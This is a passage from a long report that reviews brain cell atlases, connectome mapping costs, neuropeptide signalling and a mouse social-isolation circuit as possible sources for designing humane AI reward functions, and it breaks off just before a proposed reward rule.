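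How the brain develops in the embryo might also explain much of the variety. Yao and colleagues could assign cells to the right subclass 94 per cent of the time using only transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off and guide development. Neurons that use similar genes also tend to lie close together or come from the same part of the embryo. So the genes a cell uses may reflect where it came from as much as what it does, and two neighbouring types could use different genes while doing the same job.

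*Reducing methylation of histone 3.3 lysine 4 in the medial ganglionic eminence* (2026), a study of mouse development, notes that hypothalamic cell types appear early in the embryo and diversify little after birth, whereas the cortex's local inhibitory neurons keep diversifying. Byrnes would expect this if the genome specifies the deep circuits. It doesn't rule out the developmental explanation, because the genome has to use some developmental process to build such circuits. To settle the matter, researchers would have to activate or silence the types one at a time and see what changes.

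It's also possible that most of the neuron types have nothing to do with reward. Breathing, swallowing, balance and eye movements all need circuits in the brainstem, and none of these circuits sends the cortex a reward signal. The midbrain and hindbrain, which contain many of them, have almost half of all the neuron types. Chen and Macosko partly accept this, since they include hundreds of fixed behaviours in what the steering subsystem has to store. If so, the number of types is weak evidence about the size of the reward function, and even weaker evidence about the part that concerns other people. It is also weak evidence about how long a humane reward function would have to be in code, because a programmer can add a condition without needing a new type of cell.

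Yao and colleagues agree with Chen and Macosko about what the brain regions do but disagree about how they evolved. They suggest that the lower part of the brain handles survival, including feeding and reproduction, and so has many dedicated cell types that have changed little, and that the upper part handles adaptation and diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think the number of types in the learning regions has stayed about the same, while the steering regions keep gaining new ones. This disagreement matters for the funding proposal because mice are a much better guide to human drives if the cell types in the steering regions have changed little.

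### The human hypothalamus

The best evidence comes from *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025). The team combined nuclei from the frozen brains of eight donors with public data from three more, for a total of 433,369 nuclei, about 166,000 of them from neurons. They sorted the nuclei into 452 clusters and mapped the clusters onto nine slices of tissue. They then compared 413 clusters of human neurons with 320 from a mouse atlas, using only genes that both species have.

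No mouse cluster matched 131 of the human clusters, or 32 per cent, and no human cluster matched 22 per cent of the mouse clusters. Some of these mismatches arose because the two datasets cover slightly different tissue. But in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both cover well, 30 of 91 human clusters still had no match. That could mean that about a third of the human types there are new, or that the program split the human cells more finely than the mouse cells. For the cells that drive hunger, the human data may instead be split too coarsely. The mouse atlas had 5,244 of these cells and divided them into five types, while the main human cluster had only 373, too few to tell whether it contains several types.

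Even matching cell types can work differently in mice and people. One group of cells in the hypothalamus reduces appetite. In people, the main type in this group has receptors for both leptin, a hormone from body fat, and the gut hormone GLP-1, while in mice separate cells carry the two receptors. Unlike the human cells, the matching mouse cells have a receptor for bombesin-like signals. Drugs that act on that receptor make mice eat less, and companies have tested them in people as obesity treatments.

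Tadross and colleagues also found a probable group of human cells that make vasopressin and express the gene for oxytocin and two other genes. In mice, these genes mark separate cells. Oxytocin and vasopressin are the neuropeptides that researchers most often link to social bonds, so this difference is a reason not to assume that mice and people have the same social circuits.

Other comparisons are more encouraging. The preprint *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* (Resch, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that mouse and human neurons are highly similar in the paraventricular nucleus, where many of the oxytocin cells are. *From identity to function* (Littleton, Tadross and Yeo, 2025) reviews an atlas of 465,632 hypothalamic cells from eight male macaques. Many types of neuron matched those in mice, but some did not. For instance,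 certain stress-hormone cells are inhibitory in mice and excitatory in macaques.

The human atlas still seems to be the most complete one of the adult hypothalamus. Its main aim was to help treat obesity and related conditions, and scientists at Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug semaglutide, took part. That commercial interest also benefits donors who care about social drives, because the atlas covers cells involved in parenting and bonding. But it doesn't cover the brainstem, where the mouse atlases show the most cell types.

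### What the atlases make possible

An atlas catalogs cell types, which makes it much easier to search for the cells behind a drive. Yao and colleagues found that the gene for oxytocin is highly active in only one or a few of their 5,322 clusters, so a team studying oxytocin cells in mice knows which clusters to examine. Langlieb and colleagues used their atlas to find which cell types make most use of genes linked to human traits. For autism, two types of neuron stood out, including one in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region that helps control social interactions. This is only a statistical link between human genes and mouse cells, but it gives researchers a specific type to investigate.

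The atlases also make it possible to target one cell type at a time. Researchers can deliver a gene to the brain in a form that works only in cells where certain marker genes are active. The delivered gene might make a cell fire in response to light, stop it from firing, or make it glow when it is active. The combination of markers has to be unique to one type. Langlieb and colleagues used a program to search for the shortest such combination for each cluster, and it found one for 93 per cent of them, typically with three genes. Within a single region, twice as many types needed only one or two genes, so targeting a type is easier when the tool is injected into the hypothalamus alone.

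Laboratories can also use the human atlas to check cells they grow in a dish. *Generation of human appetite-regulating neurons and tanycytes from pluripotent stem cells* (2026) describes such a comparison for lab-grown hypothalamic cells. Lab-grown cells could eventually allow experiments on human drive cells that researchers can't do in living people. They would be a poor way to study sympathy, though, because sympathy involves responding to another individual.

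### What the atlases leave out

In the example of the creature with the berries, suppose an atlas included the cells that subtract points when the companion is crying. The atlas would list the genes those cells use and where they lie. It wouldn't show that they respond to crying, that their activity counts as a penalty, or whether the penalty is 8 points or 60. The size of the penalty could depend on the number and strength of connections, which an atlas of RNA doesn't measure.

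Littleton and colleagues note that RNA also doesn't always correspond closely to the proteins that do a cell's work, and that nobody has yet measured proteins cell by cell in the hypothalamus. In *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) write that earlier atlases of the mouse brain didn't combine gene use with the shapes and electrical behaviour of cells. They try to do so in their own atlas.

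The mouse atlases probably list nearly all the cell types. Langlieb and colleagues estimate that they found about 90 per cent of the types they could hope to discover. But nearly all the mice in both catalogues were seven to ten weeks old, and if caring for pups changes the cells involved, these samples might not show it. Little is known about most of the types beyond what the atlases record. Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem the brain's "dark matter", and Langlieb and colleagues say that modern neuroscientists have largely not studied a substantial fraction of the types.

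Neither team estimates what it would cost to study the rest. The cost depends mostly on how many types matter for social drives, which the atlases don't show. The deep groups in the table contain about 3,900 clusters. Suppose that it takes two researcher-years to find out what one type does, and that one cluster in fifty takes part in a social drive. The work would then cover about 80 types and take 160 researcher-years, which a handful of laboratories could manage in a decade. If one in five takes part, it would cover about 780 types and take 1,560 researcher-years. Both fractions and the two-year figure are invented. A donor could pay for a pilot study of a few dozen types to get better numbers before funding the whole job.

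## Wiring maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem

A connectome, which maps the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them, could show how cells in the berry-eating creature's brain receive the signal that its companion is crying, and which cells they send the penalty signal to. An atlas can't show either. Marblestone and Payne want Congress to pay for connectomes of whole small mammals. Such a map would cost billions of dollars with established methods, but they expect the price to fall to about $30 million.

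### Tracing neurons with electron microscopes

To see whether two neurons form a synapse, researchers need to make out details about 20 to 30 nanometres across, which are too small for an ordinary light microscope. Electron microscopes can show them, but electrons don't travel far through tissue, so researchers have to image it in layers less than 100 nanometres thick. Some teams cut the whole sample into slices and photograph them. Others repeatedly photograph the sample's surface and shave off a thin layer. Software then lines up the images, follows each neuron from one image to the next, and marks the synapses.

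The software sometimes loses a thin fibre and breaks one neuron into pieces, or merges two neurons into one. A merge could make a hunger cell seem to receive all the inputs of an unrelated neighbour. People therefore check and correct the tracing, a step called proofreading. Thoroughly tracing about 1,500 neurons in the cubic-millimetre map of mouse visual cortex took years of revision and over a million manual corrections, according to *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025).

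Proofreading is the main bottleneck in mapping a brain's wiring. It took about 95 per cent of the more than $40 million spent on mapping a fruit fly's brain, according to Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome, estimates that proofreading a whole mouse brain would take roughly 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. A different dataset gives a similar figure. Experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in a cubic millimetre of human cortex, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*. At that rate, the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 245 million hours, or about 120,000 person-years. That is probably too low, because a cubic millimetre cuts off most of the long fibres that a whole brain would contain.

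The second bottleneck is damage to the slices. If a slice tears or goes missing, the software can lose track of the fibres that ran through it. Payne and colleagues write that nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions, and a mouse brain contains about 500 cubes of that size. They have a reason to stress this problem because they are developing a competing method. However, Wellcome also calls for investment to make the project less risky.

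### Swelling the tissue and labelling the cells

Light microscopes can map brain wiring if researchers enlarge the tissue first. In expansion microscopy, they soak a slice in chemicals that form a gel, then add water. The gel swells and pulls the proteins in the tissue apart evenly, so details that were too close together for a light microscope to distinguish become visible. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used this approach to reconstruct brain tissue densely enough to follow individual synaptic connections, which light microscopy had not allowed before.

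Even with expansion, people still have to proofread the tracing. E11 Bio, the non-profit Payne leads, tries to reduce that work by giving each neuron its own label. Payne and colleagues designed 18 variants of a protein, each with a tag that a matching antibody can recognise. They put the genes for these proteins into harmless viruses and injected the mixture into a mouse's hippocampus. Each infected neuron received a random set of the genes and filled with the corresponding proteins. The team swelled the tissue to five times its original size, then stained and photographed it in seven rounds to identify each cell's combination of proteins, which they call its barcode.

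With 18 tags there are 262,143 possible barcodes, excluding the one with no tags. But some are much more common than others, because each tag reached only about a fifth of the cells. If the tags spread independently, two cells agree on a given tag with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on all 18 with probability 0.68¹⁸, or about one in a thousand. If each tag reached half the cells, the chance of agreeing on all 18 would be about one in 262,000, so viruses that infect neurons more reliably could help as much as extra tags. In the pilot, 80 per cent of the cells had a barcode that was unique within the dataset.

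With the barcodes, the software could follow labelled neurons eight times as far before making an error as it could with a single colour. It could also use the barcodes to reconnect fibres across gaps, which would help with damaged slices. This is a good result for a first test, but the gain applies only to neurons that the viruses had labelled, and the pilot covered 0.01 cubic millimetres, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. The main bottlenecks are therefore labelling nearly every neuron distinctively and applying the chemistry to much larger pieces of tissue.

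Neither route has proved clearly better. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) compares the two and says a mouse connectome may be within reach soon. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, consider electron microscopy the most successful method so far, but they find expansion especially exciting because researchers can stain the same tissue for molecules that identify its cell types.

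### What researchers have mapped

Researchers published the first connectome, of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*, in 1986 after more than ten years' work. Jain and Lichtman write that by 2021, other researchers had completed eight more worm connectomes in two years.

The most complete wiring map of a larger animal appeared in September 2026. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year. A map of a female fly's brain came out in 2024.

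Nobody seems to have published a dense wiring map of the hypothalamus or brainstem of any mammal. The closest work is on the larval zebrafish, a tiny vertebrate with both regions. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* describes how researchers imaged the whole brain with an electron microscope and reconstructed 208 neurons that process visual motion. They also mapped all 407 partners of two cells in the tectum, a part of the midbrain and so of Byrnes's steering subsystem. The images include the hypothalamus, but the team concentrated on vision. The Janelia Research Campus, which co-led the male fly project, is now applying its methods to larval zebrafish and to the adult of another transparent fish, *Danionella* (Libertad Digital's *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca* (2026)). These fish could provide the first complete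 wiring map of a vertebrate hypothalamus, though fish are distant relatives of people and the two species may have rather different social lives.

### The Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative

Marblestone and Payne published their $150 million proposal through IFP in August 2025. Congress would give the National Science Foundation (NSF) an extra $30 million a year for five years to set up a focused research organization, the kind of non-profit that Marblestone's Convergent Research launches. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage. The other $100 million would pay for staff, materials, computing and data upkeep.

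The organization would map five brains from four species, mainly with light microscopes, and check the results with an electron microscope. Two of the brains would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse. The plan includes the prairie vole because it bonds with one mate, the tree shrew because it is highly territorial and closer to primates, and the naked mole-rat because it lives in unusually cooperative colonies. Marblestone and Payne hope that comparing these animals will show which parts of the reward circuitry mammals share and which are associated with a particular social life.

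| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and a pilot volume of 10 cubic millimetres |
| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, with cell types and main signalling chemicals marked |
| 3 | Labels for the reward circuits, and an online viewer that AI laboratories can search |
| 4 | Three more species, and a public event to look for useful circuits |
| 5 | Finished datasets, a facility open to outside users, and a workshop with other government agencies |

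The timetable gives no date for the female mouse, and its first two years are very ambitious. The first-year volume would be 1,000 times the size of E11 Bio's pilot, and the second-year brain another 50 times larger. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, aimed for a tenfold increase in volume each year. At that rate, the same growth would take almost five years. The tree shrew is also a problem for the budget, because its brain is several times the size of a mouse's and needs several times as much imaging.

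The proposal calls for a "sibling" of E11 Bio to apply E11 Bio's techniques. Marblestone and Payne disclose their ties to E11 Bio. They would probably gain influence, and perhaps work, if Congress agreed to the proposal, but their ties don't make their estimates wrong.

There is no sign that Congress has funded the proposal, and IFP's page still has a call for people to build it. But the idea has gained political support. In July 2026 the White House science office recommended a large programme to map mammalian brains, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026) quotes passages from the White House report that make the same argument as Marblestone and Payne, that the work needs a lasting team of engineers and produces a public good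 that no single company can fully profit from.

The NSF has funded a project about an eighth the size of the one Marblestone and Payne proposed, which would receive $150 million, also over five years. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) reports that the University of Vermont announced the five-year, $19 million NSF project in September 2026, to build a shared imaging observatory with the University of California San Diego. Davi Bock, who leads it, has four pilot projects, and the two that NEPM describes concern animals' eye cells and single-celled organisms. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he wants to apply the technology across biology. The US National Institutes of Health also invites applications under its *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, a programme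 to develop methods for mapping whole brains, which it expects to last ten years.

Some neuroscientists worry about a moonshot. Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah told The Transmitter that he sees room for large programmes but fears they will squeeze out curiosity-driven research, which has already suffered federal cuts. This matters particularly for social drives, because if a mouse connectome were funded from the budgets of laboratories that study parenting and aggression, fewer people could say what the mapped circuits do.

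### Whether a mouse brain could cost $30 million

The published estimates are hundreds of times apart.

| Estimate | Method | Cost of a mouse connectome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | Electron microscopes | $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, plus $200 million to $300 million for imaging | Up to 17 years |
| E11 Bio, as Balwit reports | Light microscopes and barcodes | $100 million | 5 years |
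| IFP, 2025 | Light microscopes and barcodes | About $30 million "in the near future" | 2 years for the first |
| E11 Bio's lowest hope | The same, after the first brains | $10 million | Not stated |

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the Wellcome figures and adds that 20 electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years.

In his roadmap, Payne estimates that imaging with electron microscopes would cost $300 million and that aligning and tracing the images would cost $800 million, before proofreading. He expects light microscopes to cut the cost of imaging to a tenth and better software to cut the cost of tracing by a factor of 10 to 100. That would leave $30 million for imaging and $8 million to $80 million for tracing, a total of $38 million to $110 million. This range includes the $100 million estimate. The total would fall to IFP's $30 million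 only if both savings were at least as large as he hopes and people did almost no proofreading.

The forecast is weakest on proofreading. If following a neuron eight times as far before an error cuts the work by a factor of eight, the cost falls from $7–21 billion to about $0.9–2.6 billion. To bring the cost down to $10 million, the software has to cut the original work by a factor of 700 to 2,100. Payne hopes to achieve this with more distinctive barcodes and better software, and he may be right, but the pilot is far from demonstrating it.

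Past price declines give optimists some support. Researchers paid roughly $16,500 for each neuron in the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*. At $100 each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's range. At IFP's price, they would cost about 43 cents each. The price per neuron has fallen by a factor of 165 since the 1980s and would have to fall by another factor of 230 to reach IFP's price. Connectomics companies and laboratories have much better AI than they did two years ago, so the price could fall much faster this time. But mouse neurons are longer than those of a larval fish, which makes each one harder to trace.

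If E11 Bio had kept to a tenfold increase in volume each year, it would have published a map of nearly a cubic millimetre by now. Its home page, *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience*, still shows the 0.01 cubic millimetres of hippocampus, and E11 Bio doesn't seem to have announced anything larger. It may be holding results back for a paper, or it may be behind schedule.

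Byrnes wrote that it wasn't crazy to hope for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s and a whole human one in the 2030s, if all went well. A software engineer in a Princeton laboratory that helped map the fly brain replied that he was wrong. The engineer thought that even a mouse connectome in roughly a decade was somewhat optimistic, that primates would take a few decades, and that people would build AGI some other way before they could copy a brain. Byrnes answered that he had only meant it wasn't impossible, and that he was thinking of E11 Bio's barcodes.

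There is still no mouse connectome, and with a little over three years of the 2020s left, a primate connectome this decade is very unlikely. McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* cites researchers' estimates that a mouse connectome will take another 10 to 15 years. Some experts remain ambitious. Neurotech Futures describes a plan by Moritz Helmstaedter, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, to map a human connectome within ten years. He thinks it would take $10 billion to $20 billion, thousands of electron microscopes, and broad agreement on the ethics of using a donated brain.

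### Mapping only the deep regions

A donor who cares only about drives might not need a map of the whole brain. IFP's price of $30 million for about 500 cubic millimetres works out at about $60,000 per cubic millimetre. If, for illustration, a mouse's hypothalamus takes up 15 cubic millimetres and its brainstem another 85, mapping the hypothalamus would cost $900,000 at that rate, and mapping both regions would cost $6 million.

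These prices are too low for a donor funding just one map, because they spread the cost of equipment over five whole brains. Marblestone and Payne put running costs at $100 million for five brains, or $40,000 per cubic millimetre. The table adds their full $50 million equipment cost to each option's running costs.

| Map | Tissue (mm³) | Running costs | Running costs plus equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
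| Whole mouse brain | 500 | $20 million | $70 million |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | 100 | $4 million | $54 million |
| Hypothalamus | 15 | $0.6 million | $50.6 million |

With all the equipment included, mapping 3 per cent of the brain costs only 28 per cent less than mapping all of it. A small project would save more because it would buy fewer microscopes, but it would still need at least one of each machine and the same chemistry and software. The cheapest option would be to use someone else's machines. Bock's observatory is supposed to serve outside scientists, and a project could reasonably send it a block of mouse hypothalamus.

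All these numbers also assume that the price falls as Marblestone and Payne expect. At Wellcome's prices, proofreading costs $14 million to $42 million per cubic millimetre, so a fully proofread hypothalamus would cost $210 million to $630 million. But researchers don't have to proofread everything. The zebrafish team imaged a whole brain and then traced the few hundred neurons it was studying. If each neuron takes 3.5 hours, a team could trace 5,000 hypothalamic neurons in 17,500 hours, or about nine person-years. A medium-sized grant could pay for this now, provided that someone has already imaged the tissue and knows which neurons to trace. Cell atlases can help researchers identify those neurons if they stain the tissue for the right marker genes.

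Smaller maps would also be easier to combine with recordings of activity. Wellcome advises that a whole mouse connectome will be most useful alongside many smaller ones, from tissue in which researchers have also recorded neurons' activity or labelled molecules. The zebrafish team recorded its 208 neurons responding to moving images before it mapped them. A team could likewise record a mother mouse's hypothalamus while she retrieves her pups and map the same cells, then do the same with a female that has never had pups and compare the two. On the volumes assumed here, a whole mouse brain has as much tissue as 33 hypothalami, so a programme of targeted maps could cover many animals in different conditions.

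The main drawback of a targeted map is that the edge of the sample cuts through the fibres that enter and leave it. Allen Institute's *Out of the blue* reports that the longest brain cell anyone has measured in a mouse was found in research on the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus. Such a cell would run off the edge of a targeted map. Byrnes's theory depends on long connections, because his Thought Assessors sit mainly in the striatum and send their predictions down to the hypothalamus and brainstem. A map of the hypothalamus alone would show fibres arriving but not which cells they came from. Researchers could identify some of those cells by injecting a label into the striatum beforehand, but they would need to map the whole brain to identify the rest.

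A targeted map is better for studying how inborn circuits combine signals about hunger, danger or a crying pup, while a whole-brain map is better for finding out how learned ideas reach those circuits. People would also learn the most about the cortex from a whole-brain map. Targeted maps don't need a great fall in prices, so it makes sense to start with a few of them.

### What researchers have learned from fly maps

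The fly provides the best test of how useful a complete wiring map is. Researchers who compared maps of the male and female brains found that about 95 per cent of the male's cells have counterparts in the female's, and they think the other 5 per cent could account for differences such as courtship and egg laying. Anyone looking for the circuit behind courtship can therefore start with a few thousand cells instead of the whole brain.

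Marblestone and Payne want to use the same method to find the circuits for bonding, but the comparison would be harder in mammals. Male and female flies belong to one species, and most of their cells match one to one. Prairie voles differ from mice in diet, habitat and many other ways, so only a fraction of the differences in wiring would have anything to do with bonding. With one brain per species, researchers also couldn't tell differences between species from differences between individuals. It would be better to compare two closely related vole species, only one of which forms pair bonds, and better still to make several small maps of each.

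Researchers have also used fly maps to predict what neurons do. A team from Janelia and the University of Tübingen built an artificial network with the same wiring as the fly's visual system. The map showed the connections but not how strong each one is or how quickly each cell responds, so the team set these values by training the network to detect motion. The activity of the artificial neurons then resembled what other laboratories had recorded from real ones, even though the team hadn't used those recordings in training.

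The approach worked because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Nobody knows what the circuits for sympathy compute, which is what the funding is supposed to find out, so researchers couldn't choose a task to train the model on. Ila Fiete of MIT makes a similar point in the McGovern Institute article. She thinks the early results from such models are promising, and that the challenge is to repeat them for the whole brain, where researchers mostly don't know what the circuits do.

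A second model, which Payne cites as an example of what the fly map made possible, is more encouraging for research on drives because it didn't need to be trained on a task. It simulates the fly's brain with very simple neurons that all have the same properties, and uses the map to determine which neurons excite or inhibit which others. Switching on the simulated neurons that taste sugar made activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also correctly predicted the effect of activating some of the neurons in live flies. So a wiring map and little else can be enough to trace an inborn reaction from the senses to the muscles.

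But that behavior is more a reflex than a drive. A hungry fly reacts to sugar more strongly than a full one, and the model did not include hunger. Reward is even harder to model, because researchers would need to know how the signal changes what the animal learns. In the berry example, a model like this might well show the path from the sound of crying to the cells that subtract points, but it would give only a rough idea of whether they subtract 8 points or 60.

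### What a wiring map omits

Researchers have had the wiring map of the worm C. elegans for forty years but still haven't reproduced its brain activity in a computer, so it is the standard example of the limits of wiring maps. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute article that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical identity of each connection and recordings from the whole animal as it behaves.

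Wiring maps leave out some properties of single cells and synapses. Neurons differ in their ion channels, the pores that control how easily they fire, and ordinary electron-microscope images don't show these. The size of a synapse is an unreliable clue to its strength, as Patrick Mineault, the lead author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, has remarked. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can also change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its wiring. The problem may be worse in the hypothalamus than in a fly's eye, because many hypothalamic cells release neuropeptides that act on cells with which they share no synapse.

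The light-microscope methods have an advantage here because researchers can stain the tissue for particular proteins as they map it. Payne and colleagues marked five synaptic proteins in their pilot and could tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses. With more stains, they could mark oxytocin receptors or the genes that identify a cell type, and so connect the wiring to the cell atlases. Staining seems to me a stronger reason to fund the new methods than the forecast of a $30 million map of the mouse brain, because it would improve even a small map.

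Even with a complete map and all the molecules, the circuits would still be hard to interpret. Jain and Lichtman, two leading supporters of connectomics, argue that evolution builds brains out of accidents and makeshift fixes, so people may never reduce a circuit to a simple explanation. They suggest counting a circuit as understood when an AI model can predict what it will do, for instance after someone silences a few of its cells.

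That standard would be good enough for many medical uses but is less suited to AI safety. An engineer could in principle connect a simulated vole hypothalamus to an AGI and use its output as the reward, without understanding it. But the simulation would include whatever makes voles attack strangers, and nobody could remove that part without first identifying it. Byrnes wants to increase compassion and eliminate spite, so he needs an explanation that would let a programmer adjust each one. To get one, researchers would have to learn what individual groups of cells contribute by switching them on and off in living animals and watching how the animals treat each other.

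## Neuropeptides and experiments on social-drive circuits

Experiments on living animals also let researchers study neuropeptides, which ordinary wiring maps leave out. Research on worms suggests that those maps omit a lot of the communication between neurons. In mice, Catherine Dulac's laboratory has studied one social drive in enough detail that its findings can be summarized as a rough rule.

### How neuropeptides carry a signal

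At an ordinary synapse, one neuron releases a small molecule into a narrow gap, and the neuron on the other side responds within thousandths of a second. A neuron makes neuropeptides by cutting up a longer protein, and stores them in tiny sacs called dense-core vesicles. It releases them mostly outside synapses, and they drift until they reach a cell with a matching receptor. That cell can be several thousandths of a millimetre away and have no synapse with the sender. According to *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023), peptides also act for longer than synaptic signals, and animals of all kinds use them to control feeding, sleep, arousal and reproduction.

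Drives need signals like these because a drive such as hunger has to last until the animal eats, and it changes many things at once. A neuron that releases a peptide can influence many cells without sending a separate fibre to each. In the berry-eating creature, the cells that detect crying could signal to the penalty cells this way, and a map of synapses wouldn't show the connection.

### The peptide network of a worm

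The worm *C. elegans* is the best place to measure how much a wiring map misses, because researchers know all its synapses. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues built a second map, of peptide signals, from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations and data on which genes each neuron uses and where its fibres run. They linked one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide, the second has a receptor that responds to a low concentration of it, and both have fibres in the same bundle.

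The worm's peptide network has 34 per cent of all possible links, or 44 per cent if peptides can also travel between bundles in the same part of the body. Its synaptic network has 2.5 per cent. Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both a synapse and a peptide link, which is about 5 per cent of the peptide links in the stricter, 34 per cent version. But those pairs make up about two thirds of the worm's roughly 2,300 synaptic connections, twice the share expected by chance.

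One pair of neurons, called CAN, exchanges many peptide signals with the rest of the nervous system, and a worm dies without it. The pair looks almost isolated on the wiring map because it has no chemical synapses.

However, this map is based on gene expression and test-tube chemistry, so it shows only which neurons could signal to each other. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured actual signalling in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* by activating neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light while recording the others. Of the 23,433 pairs they tested across 113 worms, 1,310 (6 per cent) passed a strict test for a reliable response.

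They then tested whether the wiring could predict these responses. A computer model based on the synapses did very badly, and the fit was still poor after they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to match the data. The model did somewhat better for mutant worms that can't release the contents of their dense-core vesicles properly, as one would expect if signals outside the synapses cause part of the mismatch.

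Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that responded in normal worms but not in the mutants. These pairs probably communicate without synapses, and some signals of this kind arrived in less than a second. They make up only 4 per cent of the responding pairs, but the test misses any pair that communicates both with and without synapses. The mutation also disrupts the release of chemicals such as dopamine, so peptides may not explain all 53.

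Peptides can also make one neuron's effect on another the opposite of what you would expect from their synapse. The worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner, but a peptide signal makes the overall effect excitatory. Someone who inferred how a reward circuit works from its wiring could therefore mistake a penalty for a bonus.

The worm's percentages probably don't apply to mammals. Randi and colleagues point out that peptides spread by diffusion, which may be slower, weaker or more local in a large brain. But Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that most if not all neurons in the mouse cortex use several peptide genes and receptors, so a mammal's brain is likely to have a second network, made of peptide signals.

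### A mouse's need for company

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), from Dulac's laboratory, studied how isolation affects mice. They separated a female from the sisters she lived with and reunited her with one of them for ten minutes after one, three and five days alone. They used females because isolated males tend to fight or mate. The longer the mouse had been alone, the more time she spent sniffing her sister, grooming her and crawling under her. This rebound stopped growing after the fifth day, and an hour together satisfied the need. Isolated mice didn't investigate objects more than usual or seem more anxious, so they apparently wanted company in particular.

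The team next recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, through a lens implanted in the brain. One group of neurons, the "isolation neurons", was active while the mouse was alone, fell quiet as soon as her sister arrived, and became active again when the team took the sister away. A second group did the opposite. In the preprint, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) counted 26 per cent of the responding neurons in the first group and 74 per cent in the second. The more active the isolation neurons were, the stronger the rebound. Two strains of mice had similar numbers of these neurons, but the neurons were more active in the strain that sought company more.

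The team tested whether these cells cause the behaviour by targeting them genetically and switching them on or off with light.

| Experiment | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activate isolation neurons in a mouse that lives in a group | 10 | She interacts more |
| Activate them for 5, 10 or 20 minutes before a reunion | 7 to 11 | A rebound, stronger after longer activation |
| Activate them whenever she enters one chamber | 8 | She avoids that chamber |
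| Silence them before a reunion | 8 | A weaker rebound |
| Activate "reunion neurons" after isolation | 6 | A weaker rebound |
| Activate them whenever she enters one chamber | 7 | She prefers that chamber |
| Silence them during a reunion | 8 | No stronger rebound |

Liu and colleagues show the size of these changes in graphs but don't give percentages. The effects were consistent, since with six mice their test gives a significant result only if all six change in the same direction. But consistent effects can be small, and groups of six to eleven animals are too small to estimate their size precisely.

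The result in the last row is a partial failure. If reunion neurons alone satisfied the need, silencing them should have strengthened the rebound. The team suggests that it may have missed some of the cells, or that the brain has other ways to detect company.

The isolation neurons affect different behaviours through different connections. When the team activated only the fibres that run to the lateral habenula, a region that responds to unpleasant events, the mice avoided the chamber where they had been stimulated, but their sociability did not change. Activating the fibres to the arcuate nucleus, which controls appetite, made the mice eat less but did not cause avoidance or change their sociability.

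Part of the urge to seek company seems to depend on oxytocin. Activating the oxytocin cells in another part of the hypothalamus during isolation made the mice interact more at the reunion. Silencing those cells, or giving a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor, made them interact less. The last dose of the drug came at least six hours before the reunion, so it probably changed how the need for company built up.

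Mice seem to judge whether they are alone mainly by touch. Some were separated from their cagemates by a perforated divider that let them hear and smell the others but not touch them. After three days, their rebound in social behavior was about as strong as that of fully isolated mice. Blind and sighted mice of the same strain behaved alike, and mice with impaired pheromone detection rebounded normally. But a drug that dulled touch made the rebound last longer.

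Then the team let isolated mice run through a tunnel lined with fake fur. Thirty crossings over about ten minutes weakened their rebound, but a bare plastic tunnel did not. In a separate recording, running through the soft tunnel quietened more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and activated about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons. Stroking from an object can therefore partly satisfy a mouse's need for other mice, and AI builders would not want a machine's social drives to have the same loophole.

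### From the circuit to a reward rule

These results are enough to write a simple version of the rule, though Liu and colleagues don't give one. Let the need for company be a number between 0 and 1. It grows while the mouse is alone and falls while another mouse is touching her:

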